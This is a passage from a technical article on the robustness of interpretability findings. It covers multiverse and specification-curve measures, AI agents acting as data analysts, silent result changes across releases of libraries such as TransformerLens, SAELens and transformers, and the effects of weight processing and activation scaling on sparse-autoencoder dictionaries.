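
and the modal share is 6/10 = 0.6. The two values are equal here only by coincidence. If the other four specifications had all given "late layers", the modal share would still be 0.6, but F would fall to 0.53. For the red-card study, counting only whether each team found a significant effect, the modal share is 0.69 and F is 0.44.

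The flip rate reaches 1 only if every specification gives a different conclusion. With k possible conclusions and many specifications, its maximum is about 1 − 1/k, so 0.5 is the maximum for a yes-or-no question but well below the maximum of about 0.9 for a question with ten answers. The maximum is somewhat higher with few specifications. For example, ten specifications split five to five give 0.56. A study can therefore lower its flip rate just by stating its conclusion in broader categories.

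To see how much one choice contributes, a researcher can count only the pairs that share the same option for it. Writing n_g for the number of specifications with option g, and n_gc for the number of those that give conclusion c, Mahale's within-group flip rate is

F_within = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1)

Suppose five of the ten specifications use one evaluation metric and all give "early layers". The other five use a second metric and give "early" once, "late" three times and "middle" once. Among pairs with the same metric, 20 + 6 = 26 out of 40 agree (counting each pair in both orders), so F_within = 0.35. If everyone used the same metric, the flip rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.35, on average across the two metrics.

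For numerical results, the corresponding tool is a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of the results among the choices. Suppose a label's score is 0.90 or 0.80 with one judge, depending on the firing threshold, and 0.60 or 0.50 with another. The judge accounts for 90% of the variance and the threshold for 10%. If the second judge's two scores were swapped, the threshold would make no difference on average, because raising it would lower the score with one judge and increase it with the other. The interaction between judge and threshold would then account for the remaining 10%. A study that changes one setting at a time from a single starting point can miss such interactions, which is a good reason to run all the combinations.

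A related measure is the intraclass correlation. It applies when several specifications score the same items, such as 50 latents:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The variance between items reflects real differences between the latents, and the variance within items reflects how much one latent's score changes across specifications. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, so three quarters of the variation in scores comes from differences between the latents. In this version of the ICC, a judge who scores every latent 0.1 lower than the other judges do reduces the ICC, but some other versions ignore such constant shifts because they leave the ranking unchanged.

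### The objection that the options are not equivalent

All these measures treat the specifications as alternative ways to answer one question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers often assume this without checking. If two options are interchangeable, comparing them is a fair test of robustness. But one option may be worse because it is a less valid measure or leaves too little data to detect the effect. The options may also answer different questions, in which case different results are not a sign of instability.

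Interpretability researchers face the same problem. Setting a latent to zero tests what happens when it is off, while setting it to its average value tests what happens when its strength no longer depends on the text. A latent could matter in one test but not the other, and both results could be correct.

A multiverse combines the options for every decision, so a few bad options can end up in most of its specifications. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for each decision, only one of the 32 (3%) makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the share is 0.4%.

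Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raised depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median estimate across these 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so anyone who trusted it would have concluded that inflammation has no effect. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those were in the wrong direction.

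They then kept only the options they could justify as equivalent, which left two combinations of markers and three outlier rules. They left open whether to control for fatigue and ran a separate multiverse of six specifications for each answer. Without fatigue, all the estimates lay between 0.14 and 0.16 and were significant. These estimates fall short of 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. With fatigue, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01 and none was significant. In the invented data, both inflammation and depression caused fatigue, and controlling for such a variable distorts the relationship between its causes. The small multiverses showed that the results depended almost entirely on whether fatigue was controlled for, which the summary of the large multiverse had obscured.

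The example shows persuasively what can go wrong, but its data were constructed, so the true causal model was known. A researcher with real data might not know what role fatigue plays, and she could not work it out from the data alone because both causal models predict the same patterns.

Defenders of the method accept part of the objection. Steegen et al. had already written that when one option is clearly the most appropriate, varying it is uninformative. But they want to include every plausible option, not just the most plausible ones, because they consider reporting a single combination much more misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues add that a specification curve can sometimes make a dispute about options irrelevant. Critics of the hurricane study had argued over which storms to include and how to treat property damage. Even with the original study's choices on both points, changing almost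 any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant.

Whether non-equivalent options belong in a multiverse also depends on its purpose. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, distinguish criticising a study from drawing a conclusion about the world. If the aim is to show how many results a researcher could have reported, it makes sense to include analyses that answer slightly different questions, because researchers slip between questions without noticing. If the aim is to estimate an effect, these analyses exaggerate the uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues cite Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis of the red-card study, in which the results varied far less once they kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

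Some of the red-card analyses may also have been worse than others. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, but the dataset listed only the club and league at the time of collection, while the red cards came from the player's whole career. The organisers asked these teams to rerun their models without these variables and let them decide which version to submit.

Pruning can also introduce bias. Rohrer and colleagues expect that researchers will often be unsure whether options are equivalent, and warn that researchers could decide by looking at which options support their result. They describe two groups that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small, while the other looked at girls and social media and concluded that the association was substantial and harmful. *Crowdsourcing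 Multiverse Analyses* (2025) suggests letting a larger group choose the options, which makes it harder for one team to add or leave out paths selectively. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the whole set, with the reasons for each exclusion.

### Why ordinary p-values across specifications mislead

The results of a thousand specifications are not independent, because the specifications all use the same data and many differ in only one setting. If the data contain a fluke, most of the specifications will reproduce it, and an ordinary significance test on the thousand results would count it as new evidence each time.

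Simonsohn and colleagues avoid this problem with a permutation test, the reshuffling method that Eklund and colleagues tried on brain scans. They randomly reassign the hurricane names to the storms many times, rerun all 1,728 specifications each time, and test whether the real curve is more extreme than the shuffled ones. The shuffled curves keep the dependence between specifications, so the comparison accounts for it. Mahale computes no p-values across specifications. His error margins come from repeatedly resampling the specifications and apply only to the options he chose to include.

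The same dependence affects the measures of agreement. In the earlier example with ten specifications, adding ten near-copies of one that gave "early layers" raises the modal share from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the flip rate from 0.6 to 0.35, even though the copies add no new information. Including near-duplicates can therefore make a finding look more robust than it is, and including bad options can make it look more fragile. Short and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the processed datasets are to one another.

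The modal share depends on how many versions of each option the researchers included, so a share of 0.8 does not mean that the conclusion has an 80% chance of being true. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, in which any result from a justified specification remains possible, however rare it is. They acknowledge that few readers or authors find this reading attractive.

### AI agents as the analysts

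Recruiting dozens of expert teams takes a long time, and the red-card project ran for 20 months. Several groups have recently replaced the teams with AI agents that write and run their own analysis code. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different underlying models and prompts tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. Their estimates varied widely, and independent runs often disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Unlike a study with human teams, this design lets researchers change one property of the analyst at a time and measure the effect.

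On the red-card data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 86% of agents' analyses concluded that darker-skinned players receive more red cards, compared with 76% of human analyses. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. The human figure also depends on how each report is scored as a yes or a no, which is another analysis choice. Of the same 29 reports, 69% had found a significant effect, but the 76% comes from three data scientists' ratings of how strongly each report supported the hypothesis.

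Many runs of one model probably don't count as many analysts. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents built with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund. They disagreed much as human teams had, but much of the spread came from differences between the underlying models, each of which consistently used particular measures. When results cluster like this, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent results is n / (1 + (m − 1)·ICC), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per model, and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.5, 100 runs divided equally between two models are equivalent to about four independent results.

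Runs of one model do still differ from each other. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found different results from repeated runs with identical settings, across six models. Some of the causes were easy to overlook, such as how the code broke ties when sorting records, which changed the record that counted as a person's first. (The models in this study wrote their code in one attempt, so agents that can check and revise their work may behave differently.)

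Agents can also reveal decisions that a list written by people leaves out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises experiments by Bertran and colleagues, who sorted 1,120 logged choices into a fixed list of categories. About a third of the choices fit no category, and in one example a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. A multiverse built from such a list would have missed that choice while appearing complete.

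In the same experiments, an AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports methodologically sound, but even among the sound ones, the results shifted with the choice of model and the persona in the prompt. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore try several models and personas and publish a report that passes review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Path Maps* that AI-built multiverses could make such selection easier, because they supply many outcomes to choose from. Carp had the same worry about brain imaging, where researchers would have had to run the extra pipelines themselves.

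Seeing alternative analyses seems to make people more cautious about an extreme result. In an experiment with 48 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed some of them a single AI analysis with an extreme result and others several analyses of the same question. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the multiverse's median, though the median isn't necessarily correct. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Three analyses worked about as well as nine, or better, so readers may not need to see the whole multiverse to become more cautious, as long as the three aren't selected to favor a particular answer.

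## Can a new software release change a result when the model and data stay the same?

Developers of interpretability software have documented changes that can alter a result even when the model's weights and the text stay the same. Some of these changes raise no error. Updates to brain-imaging software such as FreeSurfer can likewise change measurements on their own. Researchers choose a judge or a firing threshold deliberately, but they usually install whichever software release is current, so a colleague who repeats the work a year later installs a different one.

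### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

Reading or changing an activation requires access to the intermediate steps of a computation that normally returns only its output. Most open language models run on transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face with separate code for each model family. Interpretability tools either rebuild these models or wrap them.

Until 2026, the popular library TransformerLens loaded each model's weights into one general transformer written by its developers, so that a script written for GPT-2 also worked on Llama. A model rebuilt this way may not behave exactly like the original. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the release announcement by the library's main maintainer, describes any divergence from Hugging Face's version as a latent source of bugs.

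NNsight, another library, runs Hugging Face's own code and intercepts values as the model computes them. This preserves the original model, but scripts then depend on details that Hugging Face may change at any time. Names also differ between models. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives corresponding parts the same names across more than 50 model variants.

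TransformerLens switched to wrapping with version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. Its new loader, the bridge, keeps Hugging Face's model and uses an adapter for each model family to connect it to the library's usual interface. Developers can still get an adapter wrong. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists common mistakes, such as leaving out the factor by which Gemma models scale their token embeddings, or using the wrong name for a small constant in the normalisation step. The second changes the numbers only slightly, so it is easy to mistake for rounding error.

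### The layer output that changed type

Llama layers used to return a tuple, a sequence of objects whose first element held the activations, so scripts got the activations with `output[0]`. NNsight's guide uses this expression throughout its GPT-2 examples. The activations are a three-dimensional array (a tensor), with dimensions for the texts in the batch, the tokens and the numbers in each activation.

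In July 2025, version 4.54 of the transformers library made Llama and Qwen layers return a tensor instead of a tuple containing it. Code that takes element 0 of a layer's output therefore now gets the activations for only the first text in the batch, where it previously got the whole tensor.

Suppose a researcher runs 32 contracts of 128 tokens each through a Llama model whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token. Before the update, `output[0]` had the shape 32 × 128 × 4,096. Afterwards, it has the shape 128 × 4,096 and contains only the first contract. A dictionary's encoder processes each token's 4,096 numbers separately, so it usually accepts both shapes. The script then computes an average firing strength that looks plausible but comes from one contract instead of 32.

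Interventions can fail in the same way. A script that removes a legal latent by overwriting `output[0]` now changes only the first contract. If the removal lowers the probability of legal words by 8 percentage points in each contract it changes, the average drop across the batch shrinks from 8 points to 0.25. The researcher could easily conclude that the latent has almost no effect.

Only some scripts were at risk. With a single text in the batch, element 0 holds the same values as before but lacks the batch dimension. Code that specifies a text, a token and a coordinate stops with an error because the array now has only two dimensions. But code that uses the shorter form `[:, -1]` to select the last token of every text now gets the last of the 4,096 numbers for every token, and whether it fails depends on what the script does next.

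Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but gives no list or count. Hugging Face's release notes for *v4.54.0* would not have helped much, because they list six breaking changes and the new return type isn't one of them. The closest entry is a paragraph about refactoring, which mentions that the developers moved the handling of optional outputs out of the model code.

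nnterp caught the change on the day of the release because it tests every model on loading. Among other things, the tests check that layer outputs have the expected shape, that attention probabilities sum to 1 and that interventions affect the output. nnterp also provides its own way to read a layer's activations, which works whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor.

Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. A shape test, for instance, detects a missing dimension but not wrong values in an array of the right shape. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also gives the example of a model that transforms its attention probabilities again after nnterp reads them, so a researcher could see correctly normalised numbers that the model doesn't use. The library displays a warning if no one has run the tests for the installed versions of NNsight and transformers.

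### Defaults that changed

The old TransformerLens loader processed a model's weights by default, which can change its activations. The new bridge leaves the weights unchanged. TransformerLens' migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour and says that calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

Updating to version 3.0 doesn't change the result of a script that still uses the old loader, which the developers plan to keep throughout the 3.x releases. The result may change when the researcher switches to the new loader, as the developers recommend, because it leaves activations unprocessed by default. The new loader also accepts the old name for the input to the first block, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, so the rest of the script can run unedited on different activation values. Applying a dictionary to these values raises no error, because activations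 have the same length with or without processing. The new default suits most dictionaries, which were trained on unprocessed activations, but a dictionary trained on processed activations needs the extra line that turns processing on.

Version 6 of SAELens changed two defaults for training new JumpReLU dictionaries, whose latents learn their own thresholds. According to the SAELens migration guide, the default bandwidth rose from 0.001 to 0.05, and the default starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

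The bandwidth is the width of a small window around the threshold. Training uses the scores in this window to approximate the threshold's gradient. The exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, since moving the threshold slightly changes nothing unless a score lies right at it. The window initially ran from 0.0005 to 0.0015 under the old defaults and now starts at −0.015 to 0.035. A score of 0.02 would therefore influence the threshold at the start of training only under the new defaults.

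The developers widened the window so that JumpReLU dictionaries would respond more during training. Since the thresholds determine which latents fire, the same script could produce a dictionary with a different sparsity after the update. The guide doesn't compare dictionaries trained with the two sets of defaults, so the size of the effect is unclear. The update doesn't affect scripts that specify both values, or existing dictionaries, whose thresholds are already fixed.

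Version 6 also removed training options that its developers considered outdated or rarely used, including ghost gradients, several ways of initialising the decoder and the option of normalising the decoder's directions. (Normalising them is no longer necessary because the sparsity penalty now always takes each direction's length into account.) Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with ghost gradients, so anyone who wants to retrain one with its original settings must use an older release or add the option back.

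SAELens' loading function also used to return a tuple containing the dictionary, its settings and a list of firing frequencies. Since version 6 it returns only the dictionary, but the developers kept the old form of the call working and added a deprecation warning, so this change shouldn't cause the kind of silent error that transformers 4.54 caused.

### Telling a bug from rounding

A new release can also change results without changing defaults or return types. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A new release may reorder such sums to make them faster. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the library that transformers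 runs on, therefore doesn't guarantee identical results across releases, or even between individual changes to the code. Processing a text in a batch can also give slightly different numbers than processing it alone.

TransformerLens' debugging guide gives typical values for the largest difference between the bridge and the original Hugging Face model in a single run:

- under 0.00005 with 32-bit numbers and "eager" attention code, which computes attention in separate steps;
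- under 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers and a faster routine called SDPA, which adds numbers up differently;
- under 0.01 with eager attention and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

As a rule of thumb for comparing two implementations with 32-bit numbers and eager attention, the developers treat a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. Differences between two releases could be smaller or larger. The developers warn that, without a measurement, nobody can tell whether a small difference comes from a bug or from accumulated rounding error.

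They recommend repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits instead of 7. A difference of 0.0003 should fall by about eight orders of magnitude, to roughly 0.000000000003, if it came from rounding. If it came from a missing scaling factor, it will stay near 0.0003, because more digits don't correct a wrong formula. The same test should work when two releases disagree, if both can run the model in 64-bit.

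A new release can change the default numerical precision. Before version 5, released in January 2026, transformers loaded models in 32-bit unless the user specified another format. It now uses the format in which the developers saved the weights, a change that Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* list under "Library-wide changes with lesser impact". For a model saved in bfloat16, the same line of code now gives activations with two or three significant digits instead of seven. Users can override the default by naming a format, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. The release notes also announce weekly minor releases instead of one every five weeks, so a six-month project will now span about 26 of them.

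### How a tiny difference grows

Most rounding differences are too small to matter, but a dictionary can magnify them because its latents switch on and off. For example, if a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5 and one release gives it a score of 0.50002 on a token, it fires with a strength of 0.50002. If another release gives it a score of 0.49998, its strength is zero. A difference of 0.00004 in the score changes the strength by about 0.5. TopK latents can jump in the same way, because a tiny change can reverse the order of the last latent kept and the first one dropped. This doesn't happen with ReLU latents, whose strength is already close to zero near the threshold.

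The number of affected tokens depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Suppose 1% of tokens have a score within 0.01 of it, spread evenly. An error of up to 0.01, the guide's limit for bfloat16, could then change whether the latent fires on at most 1% of tokens. An error of up to 0.00005 could change this on at most 0.005%. The guide's figures describe the model's outputs, so errors in a latent's score may be larger or smaller. In both cases, the latent would still fire on tokens where it fires strongly, so a label based on the strongest firings should hardly change.

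Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often rounding changes a probe's decision. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, in this case whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was spam. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size and the number format. For activations from the end of the prompt, about one in 1,300 decisions changed (0.076%). With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 decisions changed.

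This is good evidence that ordinary rounding doesn't undermine probes that read a fixed text. It is weaker evidence about releases, since Khatri used a single software environment throughout. It is also weaker evidence about dictionaries, because the probes were stable only where examples lay far from the boundary between the two classes, as most did, and examples may lie closer to a latent's threshold. Khatri also found that measures based on an activation's nearest neighbours were more fragile than the probes, so stability depends on what a researcher computes from the activations.

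Mixture-of-experts models can magnify rounding errors. They contain several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. If two experts have router scores of 0.3001 and 0.3000, an error of 0.0002 can send the token through a different network, which changes the activation much more than the original error would. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a half-precision test of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the error in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping weight processing or using a more precise format.

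Every language model also makes such a choice when it picks the next token. In Khatri's experiments with bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. At the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. The probes were then applied to different text, and 12.9% of their classifications changed where the tokens had diverged, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they had not. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports larger effects on longer answers. It tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. Over 90% of the answers still differed somewhere between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. Studies can avoid this problem by collecting activations from a fixed set of documents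 instead of the model's own answers.

Training a new dictionary magnifies small differences the most. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) compares 32-bit activations with a 16-bit copy. An existing dictionary gave each latent almost identical firing strengths on both, with an average correlation of 0.99997. But when a new dictionary was trained on the 16-bit copy, only 60.6% of the latents reappeared.

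Retraining gives a partly different dictionary after almost any disturbance, however small, so the 39.4% figure does not measure how much information the 16-bit copy lost. When the researchers changed 15,335 of the 15 billion stored numbers by the smallest possible step and retrained on the result, only 70.5% of the latents survived. When they instead added noise to the activations, making the noise a thousand times stronger lowered the agreement by only 5.4 percentage points. If this holds generally, a PyTorch update that affects only the last digits could have the same effect, even if the researcher fixes the seed and trains on the same text in the same order. The brain-imaging components that Glatard and colleagues compared across operating systems were unstable in a similar way.

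### How many findings have changed?

Nobody appears to have rerun a set of published interpretability findings under successive releases of the same library, as Gronenschild and colleagues did for brain volumes. The evidence, which consists of documented changes, bugs and experiments on rounding, shows that a release can change a result, but not how often one has overturned a published conclusion. Some bugs may also remain undiscovered because they produce plausible numbers.

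Some researchers have repeated interpretability studies for reasons other than testing a software release. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) revisits a study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a contradictory statement in the prompt. The original code was available, but many scripts needed significant changes before they ran properly, so any difference in the results could come from those changes as well as from a new release. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduced two established studies in a new framework that builds on existing libraries. This suggests that some findings hold when the tools change, but two studies chosen to demonstrate a framework can't show how often findings fail to hold.

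*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports a smaller discrepancy. An AI system reran another AI agent's circuit study of how a model predicts acronyms. The new circuit overlapped with the original, but its score for how well it matched the model was 0.72 in all three evaluation runs, compared with 0.66 in the original study. The experiment did not compare software releases, so it can't show whether software caused the difference.

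*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a larger change involving a draft head, a small network used to speed up a language model by reading its activations and guessing its next tokens. The acceptance measure for its guesses was about 0.283 in an early run. With the same model and draft head under a later release of SGLang, the software that ran them, it was about 0.0005, and no error appeared. The researchers could not fully recover the early run's launch settings, so they could not tell whether the new release or a changed setting was responsible.

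## Does preprocessing change what a dictionary reads?

TransformerLens' older loader processes a model's weights by default, while its newer one doesn't. Two researchers using the same model, text and software release can therefore give a dictionary different activations if they use different loaders. How this processing affects the dictionary depends on how the model normalises its activations and where in the network the dictionary sits.

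### What weight processing changes

Most transformers normalise the residual stream each time an attention block or MLP reads from it. GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalisation, which TransformerLens' *Further comments* breaks into four steps: subtract the mean of the activation's numbers, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each number by a learned weight, and add a learned bias. As a formula,

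LN(x) = w ⊙ (x − μ1) / s + b

Here μ is the mean, 1 is a vector of ones, s is the standard deviation, w and b are the learned weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

Folding moves w and b into the linear layer that follows. If n is the vector after the division by s, and the next layer has weights W and bias B, then

(w ⊙ n + b)W + B = n(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

where diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal. The library stores the two expressions in brackets on the right as the layer's new weights and bias, and no longer needs w and b. The layer's output stays the same, and so does the residual stream. Only the vector between the normalisation and the layer changes.

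Centring the writing weights changes the residual stream but not the model's predictions. The library adjusts the weights of the embeddings, attention blocks and MLPs so that each part's contribution to the stream has a mean of zero. This changes the stream from x to x − μ1, where μ is the mean of x's entries and 1 is a vector of ones. Layer normalisation gives the same result for both because it starts by subtracting the mean.

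The output matrix turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Centring this matrix lowers all the logits at one position by the same amount c. When the model converts the logits ℓ into probabilities, c cancels:

e^(ℓ_i − c) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j − c) = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

The default processing also moves a bias within the attention block. Each attention head takes a weighted average of "value" vectors from the current and earlier tokens. The weights sum to 1, so a bias in the value vectors adds the same constant to every average, and the library can move this constant into the block's output bias. A dictionary trained on the averages would then receive shifted inputs, but one trained on the residual stream would not.

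Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use RMS normalisation, which divides the numbers by their root mean square without first subtracting their mean. Centring the writing weights would change what such a model computes, because the mean affects the result. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, folding still works if the library folds only the weights and skips the bias and centring steps.

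| Step | What changes | What stays the same | Valid with RMS normalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding the normalisation weights | The vector between the normalisation and the next layer | Residual stream, predictions | Yes |
| Centring the writing weights | Residual stream | Predictions | No |
| Centring the output matrix | Logits | Residual stream, probabilities | Yes, unless the model caps its logits |
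| Folding the value biases | Values and averages inside each head | Residual stream, predictions | Yes, if the model has such biases |

The same loading command does different things to different models. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the library doesn't centre the output matrix of a model that caps its logits, because a constant shift changes the effect of the cap. It skips folding for mixture-of-experts models. For OLMo 2, whose normalisation is in a different place, it skips folding and doesn't centre the writing weights.

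### A latent that fires on only one of two equivalent activations

Suppose an activation has just four numbers, (3, 1, 1, −1). Their mean is 1, so centring the writing weights turns the activation into (2, 0, 0, −2). A latent has encoder weights of 0.5 each and a bias of −1.5. Its input is

- 0.5 · (3 + 1 + 1 − 1) − 1.5 = 0.5 on the raw activation, so it fires;
- 0.5 · (2 + 0 + 0 − 2) − 1.5 = −1.5 on the centred activation, so it stays silent.

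Layer normalisation gives the same output for both activations. Subtracting the mean turns each into (2, 0, 0, −2), and dividing by the standard deviation of √2 gives (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). The rest of the model therefore makes identical predictions. With RMS normalisation, the raw activation would become (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58) and the centred one (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), so the predictions could differ.

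In general, centring lowers a latent's input by the activation's mean times the sum of the latent's encoder weights, which is 1 · 2 = 2 in the example. The example is an extreme case because all four encoder weights are equal, so the latent's input depends only on the mean. Centring doesn't affect a latent whose encoder weights sum to zero.

The size of the effect in a real model depends on the size of the mean. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the vector of ones. At 90 degrees the mean is zero, so centring removes nothing, while at 80 degrees it would remove a component with 17% of the activation's length. The average angle was 90 degrees, with little spread, in both models with RMS normalisation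 and in four of the five with layer normalisation, including two Pythia models.

The exception was GPT-2 XL. Its architecture alone doesn't explain this, because a billion-parameter model that Gupta and colleagues trained with the GPT-2 architecture also averaged 90 degrees. They did not test GPT-2 small, the model behind Bloom's legal latent, but the GPT-2 XL result is a reason for caution. Centring may therefore matter a good deal for a GPT-2 dictionary but hardly at all for a Pythia one.

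### Two guides with opposite advice

The SAELens warning that default processing "may break your SAE" seems to conflict with TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, which recommends processing for direct logit attribution and calls the attributions from raw weights "wrong". Direct logit attribution multiplies what each part of a model added to the residual stream by the output matrix to estimate how much that part contributed to a token's logit.

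The two recommendations concern different calculations, and the algebra supports both. Suppose an MLP writes (1, 0, 0, −1) to the residual stream, and the output matrix has the column (1, 0, 0, 1) for the token "law". If the final normalisation has weights (3, 1, 1, 1), the MLP contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the token's logit, before the division by s. Leaving out the normalisation weights gives 1 − 1 = 0 instead. Folding builds these weights into the output matrix, so multiplying the MLP's output by the matrix gives the right answer. A researcher with raw weights can get the same answer by applying the normalisation weights herself, and the attribution is wrong only if she forgets to do so.

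A study that applies a dictionary trained on raw activations and also attributes logits can therefore use raw weights throughout, or load the model twice. Switching halfway is risky. TransformerLens warns that turning on compatibility mode changes the weights in place and that the only way back is to reload the model. If a researcher turns it on for an attribution and later applies her dictionary in the same session, the dictionary receives processed activations. (A `no_processing` option restores the library's old names for parts of the model without touching the weights.)

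SAELens' warning matters most for models with layer normalisation. The example below the warning uses Gemma 2 2B, which has RMS normalisation, so the valid processing steps leave its residual stream unchanged apart from rounding. Consistent with this, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* specifically advises people who train dictionaries to switch off the centring of the writing weights. Neither library's documentation reports how many latents change when someone ignores the advice.

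Researchers can train a dictionary on raw or centred activations, and those who later apply it can load the model to produce either kind. Only two of the four combinations are defensible, because in the other two the dictionary receives a kind of activation it was not trained on. If a multiverse analysis included all four, half of its analyses would be invalid. To test robustness fairly, researchers could train one dictionary on raw activations and another on centred ones, and give each the matching input.

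A researcher can catch many such mismatches by measuring L0 and reconstruction error on text like the developer's and comparing the results with the published figures.

### The scale of the activations

When training a dictionary, developers also have to decide how to scale the activations. Suppose they multiply every activation by c. The dictionary can keep the same directions, which have a fixed length of one, and multiply every firing strength by c. The training loss then becomes

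‖cx − cx̂‖² + λ‖cz‖₁ = c²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)‖z‖₁)

The factor c² in front doesn't affect which dictionary is best. The penalty inside the brackets changes from λ to λ/c, so c = 0.1 makes it ten times stronger. Two developers who use the same λ on differently scaled activations are in effect training with different sparsity penalties.

Scaling affects other kinds of dictionary differently. If the penalty counts firing latents instead of summing their strengths, the count doesn't change with c, so the effective penalty is λ/c², which is a hundred times stronger at c = 0.1. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, so the best dictionary stays the same apart from its scale, though the learning rate may work better at one scale than another.

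Activations differ in scale even within one model. In *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that the lengths of raw activations vary by several orders of magnitude between places in the network. Bloom used the same λ at every layer of GPT-2 small, where later activations are longer. L0 rose from 12 at the embeddings to 71 at the input to block 9, as expected if the penalty becomes relatively weaker as activations get longer. Scale may not fully explain this pattern, because L0 fell again in the last two layers and later activations may also contain more features. L0 values from different layers are therefore hard to compare without knowing the scale.

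Lieberum and colleagues divide all the activations from one place in the model by a single number, chosen so that their mean squared length is one. This lets them reuse settings across layers. After training, they build the scaling into the dictionary's weights, so users can supply raw activations. Some developers instead scale each activation separately to length one. That scaling factor differs from token to token, so they can't build it into the weights, and users have to repeat the scaling themselves.

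Other settings also depend on the scale of the activations. For JumpReLU dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues recommend a bandwidth of 0.001 with their scaling. Anthropic's convention gives activations an average length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so its activations are about 48 times longer under Anthropic's convention than under Lieberum and colleagues' scaling, and the equivalent bandwidth is 0.048. SAELens' current default is 0.05, so its old and new defaults could be much the same setting for activations on different scales.

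Whitening goes further than rescaling by making the activations' coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. Errors in directions that originally had low variance then count as much as errors in high-variance ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates raw and whitened activations separately. This is sensible because squared error means something different in each case.

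### Decoder bias and precision

Many dictionaries subtract the decoder's bias from an activation before encoding it. Since

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

a dictionary without this step can compute exactly the same thing if it has a different encoder bias. The choice can therefore affect how training proceeds, but it doesn't limit what the dictionary can represent. SAELens' developers include the subtraction even in one architecture whose original paper had no decoder bias, because they feel that centring the inputs is a good idea. They give no comparison.

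A user applying a finished dictionary has no such choice. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder bias during training, then fold that subtraction into the encoder's bias before release. Subtracting the decoder bias again shifts the input of every latent whose encoder weights have a nonzero dot product with it. If the bias in the four-number example were (1, 1, 0, 0), the second subtraction would lower the latent's input from 0.5 to −0.5 and set its output to zero.

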